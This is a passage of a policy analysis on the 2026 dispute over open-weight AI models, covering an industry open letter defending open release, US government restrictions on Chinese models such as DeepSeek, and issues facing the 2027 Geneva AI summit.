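On 24 July, while Washington was debating how to respond to Moonshot, a group of technology companies published an open letter. Microsoft, one of the signatories, has it on its website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Reports of the number of signatories differ because companies kept joining. MLex's *US technology companies defend open-source AI models* (2026) reported "dozens" on the first day, and Microsoft reported more than 270 by 3 August.

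The final list of signatories includes NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI. Anthropic is not on it, although its chief executive has said he does not support a ban on open-weight models. Non-American signatories include Mistral, the German companies SAP and Siemens, and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo.

The signatories compare open weights to the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose code now supports most of the internet. Much of their economic case repeats earlier arguments about cost, competition and dependence on one supplier. They add that a business can use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one.

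They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In response, they mainly argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also repeat the argument from Mozilla's 2023 statement that outside scrutiny makes models safer, and warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

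The letter's argument about defenders shows that they need access to strong models, but a closed developer can give them that access first. The British institute's case for a preparation period depends on defenders using the best closed models before attackers get an open equivalent. Publishing the weights of the strongest model would give it to attackers and defenders on the same day. The letter's argument is stronger for defenders whom closed developers overlook, such as a small hospital or a ministry in a country that Washington does not trust.

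The signatories ask policymakers to widen access to compute, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They do not say what evidence would justify a restriction, or whether a model could ever be too dangerous to publish. They want narrow legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction through distillation, and no general limits on the technique.

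Commercial interest explains many of the signatures. NVIDIA sells chips to whoever runs a model, and cloud companies rent out the computers to run it on. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, since it mainly sells access to closed models. But the letter does not commit any signatory to release a model, and a general defence of openness may help a company that publishes some weights and wants to avoid regulation of its other models.

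Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". His language was extravagant, but it may reflect a practical worry that developers could struggle to recover the cost of training frontier models if everyone can download a near-equivalent for free. K3 only partly supports this, because Moonshot was charging for access, had more customers than it could serve, and sells large hosting companies a separate licence.

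The British institute does not oppose open release in general and accepts the usual benefits of open models, but it describes the risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities. The signatories concede the facts behind that judgement but disagree about whether the danger is yet great enough to justify limits. They would wait to impose limits until harms are "real and demonstrated".

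Three days later, China's commerce ministry cited American industry in its own defence. It said large American multinationals had called distillation widespread and wanted companies to be free to use Chinese open models. The letter supports the first point but does not mention China or Chinese models.

### American measures against Chinese models

The US government has restricted where its agencies can use Chinese open-weight models and what the models' developers can buy, but it has not banned the models.

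The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had. The public learned of this only in October, when the department published the order in the Federal Register. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the order to 26 June, but *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that quotes the printed order, gives 24 July.

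Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin justified the order by saying that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the government can demand it. He also said that its service collects personal information and that officials might type sensitive material into it. These concerns, like those behind earlier bans on DeepSeek's app, apply much less to weights running on an agency's own computers. The order nevertheless covers all of the company's products, as well as third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". An American supplier that builds a tool on downloaded DeepSeek weights therefore risks losing its government customers.

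The order names no other Chinese developer and does not apply to national security systems. Agencies can ask for an exception 60 days in advance if they have a "compelling justification". Proposals in Congress would go further. The Commerce Department has acted against the developers' supply of chips.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | Removes DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Issued, and made public in October |
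| Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | Requires licences, to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres | In effect since 19 November |
| China FIREWALL Act | Would bar federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" and software built on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Would bar the Pentagon from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, and their derivatives | Proposed, as of mid-October |
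| Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies | Could punish developers for distillation | No such listings by mid-October |

The overseas computing rule may have the largest effect on future open models. Chinese companies had been renting NVIDIA chips abroad that they could not import, as Kratsios had alleged in Thailand. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company usually puts out a major release every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.AI's delayed flagship might slip into 2027 for the same reason. If these forecasts from anonymous sources prove right, governments that rely on free Chinese models will get new ones less often, though the existing weights will stay available.

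The Senate proposal is the hardest to enforce. Its definition of a derivative includes models made by fine-tuning, merging or distillation, so it could cover an American model trained on answers from Alibaba's Qwen. An inspector cannot reliably detect such training from the weights and would need to know how the developer trained the model, which most developers do not disclose.

Diplomacy has also affected when the United States acts. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that the White House had held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List to avoid raising tensions around a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. In July, China's commerce ministry cited the understanding between the two leaders when it asked Washington to drop its threats and strengthen talks on AI. The November rule suggests that good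 relations between the leaders delayed some measures but did not rule out others.

### What the dispute leaves for Geneva

Switzerland will have to deal with this dispute when it hosts the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. If open models still trail closed ones by four to seven months, the best open models then will have cyber skills similar to those of closed models released between late November 2026 and late February 2027. Delegates would be discussing the release of systems much stronger than the ones that alarmed officials in July 2026.

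Switzerland, the summit's host, can offer its own model, Apertus. The Apertus team publishes its training data as well as its weights, so outsiders can look for text taken from another company's model. Nobody outside Moonshot can do this with K3. A government that worries about distillation, or an agency that has to prove its software contains no banned derivative, therefore has a practical reason to prefer the Swiss approach. But Apertus does not compete at the frontier and few people consider it dangerous, so the summit cannot resolve the security dispute by using it as an example.

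Agreement on testing is a more realistic goal for Switzerland. The British and American institutes published results for K3 within a week of its launch, before the weights came out. A similar arrangement with more countries could give governments a warning before each major release and give APEC's phrase about security assurance a concrete meaning. China would have to take part for this to cover most of the leading open models, and developers would have to accept that a bad result might be a reason to keep the weights private.
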